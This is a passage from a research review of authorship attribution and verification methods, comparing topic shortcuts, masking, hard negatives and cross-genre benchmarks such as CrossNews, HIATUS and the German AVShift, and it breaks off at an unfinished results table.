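Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, tested how much a network relies on topic. They built 210,000 training examples from conversations in 100 subreddits, Reddit's themed forums. Each example contained two posts by the same author and one by someone else. They made three versions of the data, taking the other author's post from the same conversation, the same subreddit or anywhere in the collection. The same-author pairs did not change between versions. The table shows the AUC of networks based on RoBERTa.

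| Strangers' posts in training | Test: anywhere | Test: same subreddit | Test: same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorship training | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Anywhere | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Same subreddit | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Same conversation | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

The network trained on random strangers had the highest score in the table, 0.79, but fell to 0.58 when the strangers in the test came from the same conversation. A network could get the higher score with very little knowledge of style, because in the random test both texts came from the same subreddit in 55% of same-author pairs and 2% of different-author pairs. A program that recognised subreddits perfectly and ignored style would have an AUC of about 0.77.

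Training on different authors from the same conversation stops the model from relying on shared topics to match authors, but it lowers the score on the easy test from 0.79 to 0.71.

Hard negatives can also create a shortcut in the opposite direction. In the hardest version, the two posts in every different-author pair came from the same conversation, but this was true of only 27% of same-author pairs. A network could therefore learn that two posts from the same conversation must have different authors. A network that recognised conversations perfectly and followed this rule would have an AUC of about 0.87 on the hardest test and 0.37 on the random one. The actual network scored about 0.70 on all three tests, so it can't have relied much on the rule.

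Some content still helps tell authors apart within a conversation. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one post mentions "my husband" and another "my wife", the posts probably have different authors. The method also needs data that contains conversations, which rules out most novels and reviews.

### Does an embedding prefer style or content?

Wegmann and colleagues also devised a direct test called STEL-or-Content. It gives the network a sentence and two alternatives, one in the same style with different content and one with the same content in a different style. For example, the sentence might be "gonna be late, sorry!!" and the alternatives "cant find my keys lol" and "I apologise, but I shall be delayed." The network passes if its vector for the sentence is closer to the first alternative. A network that chose at random would pass half the time.

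RoBERTa without authorship training passed 5% of the time. Training with random strangers raised this to 24%, and with strangers from the same conversation to 42%. Even the best network matched texts by content more often than by style. Its pass rate also varied widely, from 69% on formality to 24% on simple versus complex wording and 4% or less on contractions and on spellings such as "4get".

The test is hard because the wrong answer often shares most of its words with the original sentence. Because a network could pass by avoiding shared content, without recognising style at all, Wegmann and colleagues also used a version in which content gives no help. On that version, all the trained networks got 71% to 73% right, less than the 80% that RoBERTa achieved before training. Training with other authors who were harder to tell apart changed how much the networks relied on style relative to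 content, but it didn't make them better at recognising these kinds of style.

When Wegmann and colleagues grouped posts by their vectors, the groups differed in final punctuation, line breaks, lower-case "i" and the shape of the apostrophe. Some of these are personal habits, but the shape of an apostrophe can depend on the keyboard or the software. A network that relies on it may fail to recognise a writer who changes phones.

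An embedding can score low on this test and still be good at finding authors. In *STEB* (Rivera Soto, Wegmann and Aggazzotti, 2026), a benchmark of style embeddings, LUAR was far ahead at retrieving authors, while the conversation-trained network was ahead at ordering texts by style.

In *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?*, Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues (2023; not the Wang who wrote the survey) tested LUAR on query texts reworded by an automatic paraphraser, which kept the content roughly the same. They measured performance by mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 when the right author comes first, 0.5 when the author comes second, and so on.

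| Site | LUAR, original | LUAR, paraphrased | Sentence-BERT, original | Sentence-BERT, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.263 | 0.026 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
| Amazon | 0.266 | 0.025 | 0.165 | 0.069 |
| Fan fiction | 0.325 | 0.139 | 0.203 | 0.167 |

Paraphrasing the texts cut LUAR's score by about 90% on Reddit and Amazon, so LUAR depends heavily on how people phrase things. The score fell less on fan fiction, by 57%, perhaps because paraphrasing leaves character names unchanged. These results support the view that LUAR captures style, although paraphrasing also replaces some topic words.

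Wang and colleagues also report that the loss from paraphrasing grew from 0.169 to 0.261 as the number of training authors rose from 100,000 to five million. They suggest that better attribution comes partly from greater sensitivity to style. But the score before paraphrasing grew too, and paraphrasing removed about 90% of it in every case, so the larger networks were better at finding authors without depending more on wording.

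### Choosing pairs or masking words

Choosing harder pairs makes topic less useful without removing any words. Masking removes topic words from the text, as in the text distortion that helped character n-grams, but it has mostly lowered scores with neural networks.

In *Idiosyncratic but not Arbitrary*, Zhu and Jurgens (2021) used reviews by about 129,000 Amazon customers, each of whom had reviewed products in at least two categories. Half of the same-author pairs and half of the different-author pairs came from a single category, so knowing whether two reviews shared a category did not help predict whether they shared an author. The best network had an F1 of 0.831 on the full text. It scored 0.786 when all the content words were masked in training and test, and 0.795 when only the content words were kept.

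Function words alone therefore accounted for most of the performance. Content words alone did slightly better, even though the broad product category could not help identify authors. Their value may come partly from narrower topics, such as an interest in one brand, and partly from personal preferences, such as "purchase" over "buy", both of which masking removes.

Fincke and Boschee (2024), in *Separating Style from Substance*, compared the two approaches under a change of genre. They trained on two documents per author from eight sources, including Reddit, news, books and Amazon reviews. To make same-author pairs harder, they chose each author's two least similar documents, as measured by Sentence-BERT, and dropped authors whose documents were all too similar. To make different-author pairs harder, they filled each batch with authors who had a document that the network placed close to documents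 by others in the batch. For comparison, they trained a network on random pairs after replacing every content word with its part of speech.

They tested the networks on the HIATUS collection, in which the same people wrote in five genres. The table gives Success@8.

| Same-author pairs | Strangers | Within a genre | Across genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.570 | 0.225 |
| Random, content words masked | Random | 0.459 | 0.199 |
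| Least similar documents | Random | 0.561 | 0.289 |
| Random | Similar documents | 0.713 | 0.311 |
| Least similar documents | Similar documents | 0.664 | 0.367 |

Masking topic words lowered the score even across genres, where those words should be least reliable. Training on harder different-author pairs raised the score both within and across genres. Harder same-author pairs helped across genres but lowered the score within a genre, where similar content is still useful evidence. Using these same-author pairs also left only about half as many training authors, so the improvement across genres came despite less training data.

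Whether a wider range of sources helped also depended on the choice of strangers. With random strangers and hard same-author pairs, training on all eight sources instead of Reddit alone lowered the score across genres from 0.319 to 0.289. With similar strangers, adding the other sources raised it from 0.341 to 0.367. Each training author came from a single source, so a network trained with random strangers could distinguish many of them by source, as in LUAR's training on two sites.

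Kim, Zhang and Jurgens (2025), in *Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation*, found a mask that does help. They treat the most frequent word fragments in the training data as function words and mask the others at random, at a rate of 20%, choosing again each time the network sees a text. They masked only the training texts. The mask uses only frequency and chance, although Wang's survey describes it as learned. The table compares it with fixed masks on English text, again using Success@8 in per cent.

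| Mask in training | Domains seen in training | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 14.6 |
| Random, mostly content words | 24.7 | 16.2 |
| All proper nouns | 19.1 | 13.0 |
| Everything except stop words | 10.3 | 7.9 |

Rivera Soto and colleagues had already seen a similar effect without exempting function words. Masking 45% of all word fragments at random in the Amazon reviews raised the Amazon-trained network's score on Reddit from 23.7% to 26.4%, with no loss on Amazon. That gain is small compared with the 65.6% scored by the network trained on Reddit.

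### Why fixed masks help some models and hurt others

One likely reason is the amount of training data. An n-gram classifier learns from a few texts per candidate. If all of a candidate's known texts are about politics, they don't show whether "parliament" reflects the topic or the writer, and a mask supplies that missing knowledge. A network trained on hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom write about more than one topic, can learn which words to discount. For such a network, a fixed mask mainly removes evidence of personal word choice.

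This would also explain the main exception, in which masking proper nouns improved LUAR's scores on all three sites after Wang and colleagues trained it on fan fiction. The fan-fiction set was the smallest and least varied of the three, and 35% of its nouns were proper nouns, compared with 20% to 22% on the other sites. Masking proper nouns worsened the scores in Kim and colleagues' much larger and more varied collection.

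Kim and colleagues offer a different explanation. Words that are always masked in training appear in the test texts, while a random mask leaves every word visible some of the time. This mismatch probably contributes, but it can't be the full explanation. Wang and colleagues created the same mismatch when they masked nearly half of all tokens, and the losses were mostly minor. Zhu and Jurgens avoided the mismatch by masking the test texts too, and their network still lost 4.5 points.

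The tests also differ. Masking has helped n-gram models mostly when the topic or genre changed, but many tests of embeddings leave topic as a useful clue, so one would expect masking to lower accuracy. Wang's survey describes a 2018 study by Sundararajan and Woodard in which masking proper nouns raised a character-based model's accuracy on new topics in the *Guardian* corpus from 70.4% to 80.3%. Masking common nouns made almost no difference there, but it lowered the same kind of model's accuracy by 14 points on film reviews, where the domain did not change.

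That still doesn't explain why Fincke and Boschee's mask lowered the score across genres, where it should have had the best chance of helping. According to Wang's survey, nobody has yet tried the same masks on both kinds of model with the same texts, so the type of model, the words removed and the test itself all remain possible causes.

### Old and new methods under domain shift

The n-gram methods are still useful. *On the State of the Art in Authorship Attribution and Authorship Verification* (Tyo, Dhingra and Lipton, 2022) compares old and new methods on the same versions of fifteen datasets. Its n-gram system combines characters, parts of speech and summary statistics. The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of this system and a BERT classifier on the student corpus (CMCC) and the *Guardian* corpus. In the ordinary split, training and test texts come from the same mix of topics and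 genres.

| Corpus and test | N-grams | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| CMCC, ordinary split | 86.5 | 60.3 |
| CMCC, new topics | 82.5 | 49.2 |
| CMCC, new genres | 84.1 | 45.2 |
| *Guardian*, ordinary split | 100 | 84.2 |
| *Guardian*, new topics | 86.9 | 75.6 |
| *Guardian*, new genres | 87.2 | 75.6 |

The n-gram system won all six tests, four with a change of topic or genre and two without. Domain shift made BERT's disadvantage larger on the student corpus but smaller on the *Guardian* corpus. These results are better evidence about small datasets than about which method copes better with a new domain. Across all their attribution tests, Tyo and colleagues found that n-grams did better with less than about 50,000 words per author and BERT did better with more than 100,000.

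BERT outperformed n-grams on three larger verification datasets, with an AUC of 0.894 against 0.774 on Amazon reviews, 0.920 against 0.541 on blogs and 0.962 against 0.874 on books. These tests involved no deliberate change of domain. On PAN 2021 fan fiction, with new authors, both methods had an AUC of 0.97. Tyo and colleagues expected BERT to overtake n-grams under domain shift too, given enough text, but had no large attribution dataset to test this.

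They also found that AUC can understate the benefit of hard negatives. Training a BERT verifier on the hardest different-author pairs in each batch raised its AUC on blogs only from 0.923 to 0.928. When the same network was used to pick the author from 50 candidates, this training raised its accuracy from 67.2% to 72.4%. In attribution, the right author must score higher than even the most similar of the 49 others, whereas a random different-author pair in verification is usually easier to tell apart.

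Some later work supports using large networks under domain shift. Fincke and Boschee's best network found far more authors across genres than ordinary contrastive training did, though they did not compare it with an n-gram system. In direct comparisons, older features can still outperform a standard classifier. Wang's survey reports that on a corpus of 45 authors with no change of topic, RoBERTa scored 0.870, while two systems based on hand-chosen features scored 0.640 and 0.690. On a different corpus with a change of topic, RoBERTa scored 0.190 and both older systems scored 0.290. The two corpora differ in more than topic, so the size of the reversal does not measure the effect of topic alone.

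## Datasets that follow the same authors across genres

In the tests on Reddit, Amazon and fan fiction, the writers changed along with the platform. Ma, Le and colleagues (2025) set out to remove this confound in *CROSSNEWS*. Isolating the effect of genre requires a dataset that follows the same people from one genre to another.

The student corpus follows only 21 people across genres, and the PAN tests of 2022 and 2023 follow only 112. Larger collections are scarce because a username on one site rarely identifies its owner on another, and many people write under pen names. A researcher must either link accounts to real people or recruit people to write in several genres. Ma and colleagues linked accounts to build the CrossNews dataset. The corpora of HIATUS, a US government research programme, rely mainly on recruited writers.

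### Linking journalists to their tweets

Journalists sign their articles, and many also post on Twitter (now X) under their own names. Ma and colleagues used this to build the larger part of CrossNews, the "silver set", automatically:

1. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts about people and things, for English-speaking journalists who had a Twitter account and had written for free news websites.
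2. They collected articles from those websites and extracted the authors' names.
3. They compared these names with the names in Wikidata and accepted a match if a measure of spelling similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, was above 0.95.
4. They downloaded up to 600 tweets for each matched journalist and kept up to 200 articles.

This produced 2,260 journalists with about 65,600 articles and 1.08 million tweets. The articles are unevenly spread, and the median journalist has only six.

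Matching by name can fail, for example when two reporters have the same name. Three annotators linked a sample of 300 journalists by hand, and from this Ma and colleagues estimate that the automatic method is right 93.6% of the time. At that rate, roughly 145 people in the silver set are linked to the wrong Wikidata entry, and so probably to somebody else's tweets.

These errors do not affect the test labels, because the researchers used the silver set only for training and tuning. For testing, they built a "gold set" of 500 journalists and found their accounts by hand: 175 from the *New York Times*, 155 from the *Guardian* and 170 from the *Times of India*. Each journalist has 100 articles and 100 tweets. None of the three newspapers appears in the silver set.

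### Training on one genre and testing on another

The verification test has three types of pair (two articles, two tweets, or one of each), with 20,000 pairs of each type. Half of the pairs have a single author, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Because a single tweet is very short, the researchers joined tweets into samples of at least 500 characters. They trained each model on one type of pair from the silver set and tested it on all three. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

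| Model | Training pairs | Two articles | Two tweets | Article and tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | Two articles | 69.5 | 49.5 | 52.4 |
| N-grams | Two tweets | 51.1 | 69.4 | 52.5 |
| N-grams | Article and tweet | 58.3 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| LUAR | Two articles | 73.7 | 61.1 | 59.8 |
| LUAR | Two tweets | 68.6 | 72.9 | 63.7 |
| LUAR | Article and tweet | 75.5 | 69.6 | 67.8 |
| Llama 3, prompted with a list of style features | None | 76.1 | 84.9 | 58.9 |
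| SELMA | None | 85.8 | 66.1 | 78.5 |

The n-gram model performs equally well on articles and tweets when it is trained and tested on the same genre, but what it learns from one genre is almost useless for the other because it relies on genre-specific features. Its most heavily weighted features include "said", "trump" and quotation marks for articles, and hashtags, exclamation marks and the @ sign for tweets.

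The 49.5% figure needs some care. The same model's F1 on tweets was 66.3, and together the two numbers imply that it answered "same author" for almost every pair of tweets. Its cut-off was clearly wrong for tweets, but it may still have ranked the pairs better than chance. Ma and colleagues do not report AUC, which would measure this. The mixed pairs are more convincing evidence of failure, because the model accepted about 72% of the true matches and 67% of the false ones.

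Training on mixed article–tweet pairs helps to separate the two kinds of domain shift. An n-gram model trained on such pairs reaches only 55.8% accuracy when tested on them, compared with 52.4% after training on articles. Most of its difficulty therefore lies in comparing an article with a tweet rather than in unfamiliar training data. LUAR improves more, from 59.8% to 67.8%, with little or no loss of accuracy on the other two tests. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), which uses CrossNews alongside a new German benchmark, also concludes that varied training data can undo much of the drop in performance between genres.

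### SELMA

SELMA, Ma and colleagues' own method, needs no training on authorship data. It uses a language model with seven billion parameters that its makers had tuned to produce vectors for text search. For verification, it works as follows:

1. Put an instruction in front of one of the two texts. One version reads "Retrieve stylistically similar text."
2. Run each text through the model and take the model's internal vector at a marker added to the end.
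3. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors and answer "same author" if it is above a cut-off chosen on validation pairs.

For attribution, SELMA averages the vectors of each candidate's known texts and picks the candidate whose average is closest to the questioned text. It adds an instruction only to the questioned text. The SELMA scores in the tables come from a version whose instruction briefly describes the authorship task.

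SELMA had the best accuracy on articles and on mixed pairs, where it beat the best LUAR model by almost 11 points. Its weak result on tweets is partly another cut-off problem, since its F1 of 74.6 implies it accepted nearly all the true matches but also two thirds of the false ones.

The cut-off also makes it harder to tell how much the instruction helps. Removing the instruction lowered accuracy on mixed pairs from 78.5% to 64.3%. However, the version without it accepted about 98% of true matches and 69% of false ones, so a better cut-off might have recovered some of the loss.

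The instruction made much less difference in attribution, which doesn't need a cut-off. The attribution test has 500 candidates, so random guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. Each candidate has 30 known and 15 questioned texts in each genre.

| Known texts | Questioned texts | N-grams | LUAR | SELMA, no instruction | SELMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | Articles | 61.4% | 28.3% | 52.8% | 56.9% |
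| Tweets | Tweets | 24.4% | 19.0% | 31.0% | 33.3% |
| Articles | Tweets | 8.1% | 7.5% | 15.8% | 18.4% |
| Tweets | Articles | 3.5% | 8.3% | 18.7% | 20.1% |

The n-gram model was the best of the four at matching articles with articles and the worst at matching tweets with articles. When matching across genres, SELMA picked the right journalist out of 500 nearly one time in five. Something about these journalists therefore carries over from articles to tweets, though not necessarily their style.

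### One journalist, one topic

In the gold set, 97.6% of the journalists write mainly about one of five broad topics: politics, economy, sports, culture and "other". A cricket reporter who switches from articles to tweets changes genre but probably still writes about cricket. For most authors in CrossNews the topic hardly changes, although Ma and colleagues classify the dataset as cross-topic as well as cross-genre.

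The newspaper is another possible shortcut. Two journalists picked at random from the gold set work for the same newspaper a third of the time. If the researchers drew the different-author pairs at random, a program that recognised the newspaper perfectly and ignored the author would be right on every same-author pair and on two thirds of the others, for an accuracy of 83%. SELMA scored 85.8% on articles and 78.5% on mixed pairs. Spelling, place names and politics could all help separate a reporter in Delhi from one in New York, in tweets as well as articles, though these scores don't show that SELMA recognises newspapers.

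Ma and colleagues tested the effect of topic within each genre. They compared 75 randomly chosen journalists, using their texts on all topics, with 75 who wrote mainly about global politics, using only their texts on that subject. In verification, nearly every method did worse on the politics group. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 9 points on articles and 3 to 19 points on tweets. The largest loss was Llama 3's, from 84.9% to 65.9% on tweets, so topic differences contributed a good deal to its excellent score in the main test.

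The n-gram model's score on article attribution rose from 45.6% to 65.8% when the topic was fixed. Ma and colleagues suggest that personal phrases stand out more when everyone draws on a smaller vocabulary. They may be right, but the same kind of model scored 61.4% with 500 candidates, so 45.6% with only 75 is surprisingly low. The two scores also come from different groups of people, so I would not rely much on the size of this gain.

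SELMA, by contrast, fell from 64.4% to 52.2%, and its other versions lost about 10 points. This result suggests that SELMA picks up subject matter, as one would expect from a network built for text search. On tweets, however, fixing the topic changed its attribution scores by less than 6 points in either direction.

Ma and colleagues do not report the most useful test, which would match articles to tweets when all the candidates write about the same subject. SELMA's 78.5% is the best cross-genre result on CrossNews, but without that test it is weak evidence that an author's style carries over from articles to tweets.

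### Recruited writers in the HIATUS corpora

Recruited writers can be asked to change subject as well as genre. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the HIATUS programme (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure) in September 2022, according to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022). The programme has two conflicting aims: to identify authors, such as those behind online disinformation, and to protect writers whom identification would endanger.

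Each corpus combines "background" texts from the web with "foreground" texts by recruited writers, who imitate the style and subjects of the background texts. IARPA (2025) lists these English genres:

| Phase | Genres | Words per text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Board game reviews, instructions, citizen journalism, literature forum posts, science forum posts | 350 or more |
| 2 | Pet forum posts, stories about work, product descriptions, obituaries, film and TV reviews | 100 to 350 |
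| 3 | Free ads, poems, Stack Exchange comments, Wikipedia edit summaries, album reviews | 20 to 100 |

Phase 2 added Russian, and phase 3 added Chinese and Arabic, although the recruited writers had not yet written their Arabic texts as of December 2025. Researchers call the English corpora from the first two phases HRS1 and HRS2.

In phase 1, writers chose their own genres and wrote between one and eight texts in each, according to the official description by IARPA (2024). This contradicts Wang, who writes that every recruited writer produced all five genres. From phase 2 on, the organisers assigned the genres and asked for at least four texts in each. But HRS2 has only 631 texts by 37 people, an average of 17 per person, so they cannot all have written four texts in each of five genres.

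The writers are not representative of the public. In phase 1, 90% were under 40, 66% were men and 51% had a graduate degree. The organisers used a detector of AI-generated text in that phase to make sure that people did their own writing. In later phases, the writers worked in a browser tool that recorded their typing, with their consent, to reveal pasted or retyped text.

IARPA has published these collection rules and makes the corpora available to researchers. It has held back separate test sets, which it used to evaluate the teams it funded.

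### Queries, targets and distractors

HIATUS treats attribution as retrieval. In the cross-genre test, the queries are a writer's texts in one genre, and the targets, which IARPA calls needles, are the same writer's texts in other genres. Background texts from all genres are the distractors, or haystack. The usual measure is Success@8.

*Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank* (Agarwal, Barry and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HRS1. The query explains how to make a curtain tie-back, and the target is a news report on earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. One distractor explains how to make a rug, and another is an article about media coverage of the war in Ukraine. A system that matches documents by topic or genre will choose the rug instructions.

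This design largely removes the advantage that topic may give on CrossNews. BM25, a standard search method that matches words, had a Success@8 of 0.0% on both HRS1 and HRS2. Sentence-BERT, which matches meaning, scored 0.2% on HRS1 and 0.7% on HRS2.

### How SADIRI selects its training texts

The recruited writers are far too few to train a large network, and big web collections rarely contain one person's writing in two genres. Fincke and Boschee's system SADIRI, from *Separating Style from Substance*, therefore trains on each author's two least similar texts, using a change of topic to approximate a change of genre.

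The system forms batches of 74 authors from clusters of similar texts. Each author's two texts are unlike each other by design, so only one of them has to be close to the others in its cluster. Before each pass through the data, the system rebuilds the clusters from the network's current vectors. Once the network can separate two authors easily, their vectors are far apart, so the system groups them with other authors whose vectors are still close to theirs. This keeps the task difficult.

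SADIRI drops an author if even their two least similar texts have a cosine similarity above 0.2. Lowering this limit to 0.1 cut the number of authors from about 202,000 to 130,000 but raised average Success@8 across genres from 0.367 to 0.375. Raising it to 0.4 lowered that score to 0.354, while the within-genre score rose from 0.664 to 0.698. Results also varied with the genre of the query, from 0.507 for board game reviews to 0.275 for instructions.

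### Retrieve and rerank

Agarwal and colleagues kept SADIRI's method of selecting training texts but used much larger language models and added a second stage. In the first stage, a *retriever* ranks the candidates by comparing vectors, as SADIRI does. In the second, a *reranker* processes the query together with one candidate at a time and scores the pair.

Processing two texts together allows a closer comparison but takes a lot of computation. One of the HRS1 test splits has 119 queries and 34,370 candidates, so scoring every pair would take about 4.1 million runs of the model. The reranker scores only the retriever's top 100 candidates for each query, which reduces this to 11,900. Most queries still have a target among those 100. The best retriever put a target in its top 100 for 84.9% of the HRS1 queries, but in its top eight for only 42.1%.

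For each query, the reranker learns to score one text by the same author above 12 texts by other people. In ordinary web search, developers choose wrong answers for training that resemble the query. Here the reranker performed worse when trained that way, as the table of Success@8 scores (in per cent) shows.

| System | HRS1 | HRS2 |
|---|---|---|
| LUAR | 7.2 | 18.2 |
| SADIRI | 26.0 | 34.0 |
| Retriever with 0.6 billion parameters (Qwen3) | 27.5 | 30.6 |
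| Retriever with 8 billion parameters (Qwen3) | 35.7 | 51.7 |
| Retriever with 12 billion parameters (Mistral) | 42.1 | 59.9 |
| The same, plus reranker trained on texts similar to the query | 34.8 | 58.8 |
| The same, plus reranker trained on random texts | 40.2 | 66.4 |
| The same, plus reranker trained on a mixture | 48.3 | 68.4 |

The reranker made the ranking worse when all the wrong answers in its training were similar to the query. SADIRI pairs each query with a right answer on a different topic, so the reranker can succeed in training by choosing whichever text is least like the query. It then learns to avoid shared topics instead of recognising style. The best mixture of wrong answers had four similar to the query, four similar to the right answer and four random ones, so that no simple rule about topic would work.

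The full system beat SADIRI by 22.3 points on HRS1 and 34.4 points on HRS2. The larger retriever contributed 16.1 and 25.9 of those points, and the reranker added the other 6.2 and 8.5. Larger Qwen3 models did consistently better than smaller ones. The system still failed to rank a target in the top eight for about half of the HRS1 queries and a third of the HRS2 queries.

SADIRI's score of 26.0% here is well below the 36.7% that Fincke and Boschee reported for HRS1. Their figure is an average over six test sets, and Agarwal and colleagues drew new queries and candidates, so scores on HIATUS data are comparable only when they come from the same splits.

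### Few writers, and a possible shortcut

The tests are also small. Each split has 104 to 129 queries from HRS1 or 72 to 76 from HRS2, so one query changes the score by about one point. Agarwal and colleagues averaged four splits, but all four draw on the same 114 or 37 writers. Differences of a point or two between rerankers therefore mean little, though gains of 22 and 34 points are much too large to dismiss because of the small test size.

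A more serious concern is that recruited writers wrote all the targets in these splits, while the distractors came from the web. A system that could recognise texts written for the study could ignore almost every distractor without comparing style. IARPA warns that the spacing in phase 1 texts may reveal whether they began as web pages or Word documents, and the recruited writers all submitted Word documents. In HRS2, genre is also a clue, because the product genre has no background texts and every product text among the candidates is therefore a target for some query.

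An HRS2 split has about 75 queries and four to eight texts per writer in a genre, so it probably has between 10 and 20 query authors. By a rough calculation, a system that ranked all the recruited writers' texts first, in random order, would then have a Success@8 of roughly 34% to 57%. SADIRI scored 34.0% and the full system 68.4%. On HRS1, the same ranking would score at least 7%, even with all 114 writers included, and more with fewer writers.

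Such a shortcut could help to explain why every system in the table did better on HRS2, even though its texts are shorter. But none of this shows that the systems use one, and the best HRS2 score is above the whole range. Using texts by other recruited writers as the distractors would remove the problem. IARPA's 2025 release of the recruited writers' texts at least standardises the spacing and quotation marks.

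Texts written for a study may differ from those people write in ordinary life, as when someone imitates an obituary rather than writing one for a relative. Fincke and Boschee would have preferred naturally occurring texts but saw no practical way to collect enough of them across genres.

### Results from 2026

Man, Pham and colleagues (2026) report the highest recent score on HIATUS data in *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution*. Their system, EAVAE, has separate encoders for style and content, and learns to reconstruct a text from the two resulting vectors together. Another component uses the style vectors alone to predict whether two texts share an author, and the content vectors alone to predict whether they share a topic. It also generates a written explanation for each prediction.

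EAVAE averaged 72.2% Recall@8 across the five HRS1 genres, compared with 52.7% for its style encoder before this second round of training. A version with one shared encoder scored 58.3%, which supports using separate encoders. On PAN fan fiction, however, EAVAE only matched LUAR, at 66.2%.

The 72.2% is not comparable with the retrieve-and-rerank system's 48.3%. Man and colleagues report results for each genre separately and do not state that queries and targets came from different genres. Their test was evidently much easier, since LUAR scored 41.8% on it and 7.2% on the cross-genre test of Agarwal and colleagues.

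In 2026, Sung and colleagues also used the HIATUS texts to build documents with two to four authors, but again within a single genre. Instructions were the hardest genre for both models they compared. Sung and colleagues attribute this to the standard format of step-by-step instructions, which leaves writers less room to differ.

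## A German benchmark that varies genre, time and the arrival of AI writing tools

*When Writing Style Drifts* describes AVShift, a verification benchmark drawn from fanfiktion.de, where German-speaking fans publish stories, review each other's work and chat in a forum. People on the site write in several genres by choice, unlike the journalists in CrossNews, who mostly keep to one topic, and the recruited writers in HIATUS, who wrote on request. The texts date from 2004 to 2025, so AVShift can also test how verifiers are affected by a gap of years between two texts and by the arrival of AI writing tools.

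### Stories, reviews and forum posts by the same people

The researchers collected the profiles of people who posted in the forum's general chat section. They then downloaded those people's forum posts, reviews and stories, discarded texts of fewer than 50 words and truncated the rest at 3,000. One user's forum post describes a huge caterpillar falling from the ceiling, and a later anecdote in it ends with the emoticon "xD". The same user's review opens with "Hi" and has another "xD" in its first sentence, while their story follows Megatron through dark corridors in solemn literary prose.

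AVShift takes all its texts from a single site, where each person writes in all three genres under one account. This avoids the errors that name matching caused in CrossNews, and it means that a change of genre involves no change of website or community. But the results may not apply to other kinds of writer, and the sample does not represent the whole site. *Darmstadt Fanfiction Corpus 1.0 (Fanfiktion.de, 2020-2023)* (2024) contains texts by 22,738 authors from four years alone, while AVShift's story pairs span 21 years but come from 4,627 people, all of whom also chat in the forum.

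The researchers put 80% of the authors in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 10% in the test set, and kept each person in the same set for every genre. A model trained on stories and tested on reviews is therefore tested only on people who were not in its training data, unlike some of the systems in PAN's 2023 test. Each author contributes at most five same-author pairs and five different-author pairs.

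To limit topic leakage, the benchmark requires that two stories by the same author be different works, two reviews discuss different stories, and two forum posts come from different threads. The researchers left topic words in the texts. Unlike in PAN's data, two *Harry Potter* stories by one writer can form a same-author pair, and the rules don't require different-author pairs to be equally similar. Some of the scores may therefore reflect authors' tendency to keep writing about the same fandom.

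### Training on a mixture of genres

The researchers compared seven methods and chose the best of each type for their main results. The feature-based method, XGBoost, is a classifier made of decision trees that takes as input the differences between two texts on more than 4,000 counts, including word pairs, part-of-speech trigrams, character 4-grams and emojis. The embedding method, MSR, is the multilingual network that Kim and colleagues trained with random masking. The researchers tuned only its cut-off. The third method is Gemma 4, an open language model with 31 billion parameters, fine-tuned to answer whether two texts have the same author.

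They trained or tuned each method on seven sets of pairs and tested it on all seven. The table shows the size of each set, including its test portion, and the training set that gave the highest F1 on it.

| Kind of pair | Pairs | People | Average words per text | Best training set for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two forum posts | 15,272 | 2,104 | 173 | Mixture |
| Two reviews | 22,228 | 2,466 | 184 | Two reviews |
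| Two story chapters | 40,320 | 4,627 | 1,358 | Two story chapters |
| Review and forum post | 18,490 | 1,849 | 179 | Mixture |
| Review and story chapter | 26,090 | 2,609 | 786 | Mixture |
| Story chapter and forum post | 32,580 | 3,258 | 787 | Mixture |
| Mixture of the other six | 30,000 | 4,806 | 576 | Mixture |

Gemma beat the other two methods on every test set. It got its best results across genres, with an F1 of up to 0.77, when trained on the mixture. For example, training on all six kinds of pair worked better for matching reviews with forum posts than training on review–forum pairs alone.

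This is surprising because, judging by the average text length, the mixture contains only about 5,000 pairs of each kind, so a model trained on it gets far fewer examples of the tested task than a specialised model does. The total number of pairs can't fully explain the mixture's advantage, since the set of story–forum pairs is slightly larger. But the mixture includes more people than any of the cross-genre sets, which may explain some of the advantage.

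The fine-tuning method comes from *GerAV*, an earlier German benchmark. Kiefer, Leiter and Takeshita (2026) similarly found that models trained on one type of data did best on that type but generalised less well, and that combining sources reduced the problem.

### The same test with equal lengths and training sets

AVShift's genres differ greatly in text length, which strongly affects verification. Wang reports that in GerAV, F1 rose from about 0.78 with 25-word texts to almost 1 with 900-word texts. AVShift therefore has a second version in which every text has 500 words and every set has 3,640 pairs. This version shortens long texts and extends short ones with more writing by the same person.

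In this version, training on the mixture no longer helped. Gemma also lost its lead within genres. MSR had the highest scores on reviews and stories, and XGBoost on forum posts, though Gemma was close behind. On all three cross-genre tests, the best F1 fell to 0.67 or 0.68.

Those last scores don't show how much the models learned. Always answering "same author" would also give an F1 of 0.67 here, and a score of 0.67 or 0.68 is compatible with an accuracy anywhere between 51% and 76%. If the models had learned almost nothing, the choice of training genres could not have made a visible difference.

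The researchers attribute the fall mainly to the smaller training sets, and the text lengths support this explanation. Reviews and forum posts were nearly three times as long in the new version, which should have made them easier to match, yet the score still fell. The results suggest that mixing genres does not help Gemma when it has only a few thousand training pairs. It is still unknown whether mixing helps when the training sets are larger and equal in size. A fair test would compare, say, 18,000 mixed pairs with 18,000 review–forum pairs from the same number of people. When Sapkota and colleagues held the amount of text constant in the student corpus, training on several topics helped only slightly.

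But reviews were still the easiest genre after the change, so their high scores in the original version were not due to text length or the size of the training set. Reviewers may have strong personal habits, or they may keep reviewing the same fandoms.

### The models on CrossNews

The researchers tested their models on CrossNews to check whether their findings held in English. The table compares F1 scores from their best models with the two best results from Ma and colleagues.

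| Model | Training pairs | Two articles | Two tweets | Article and tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
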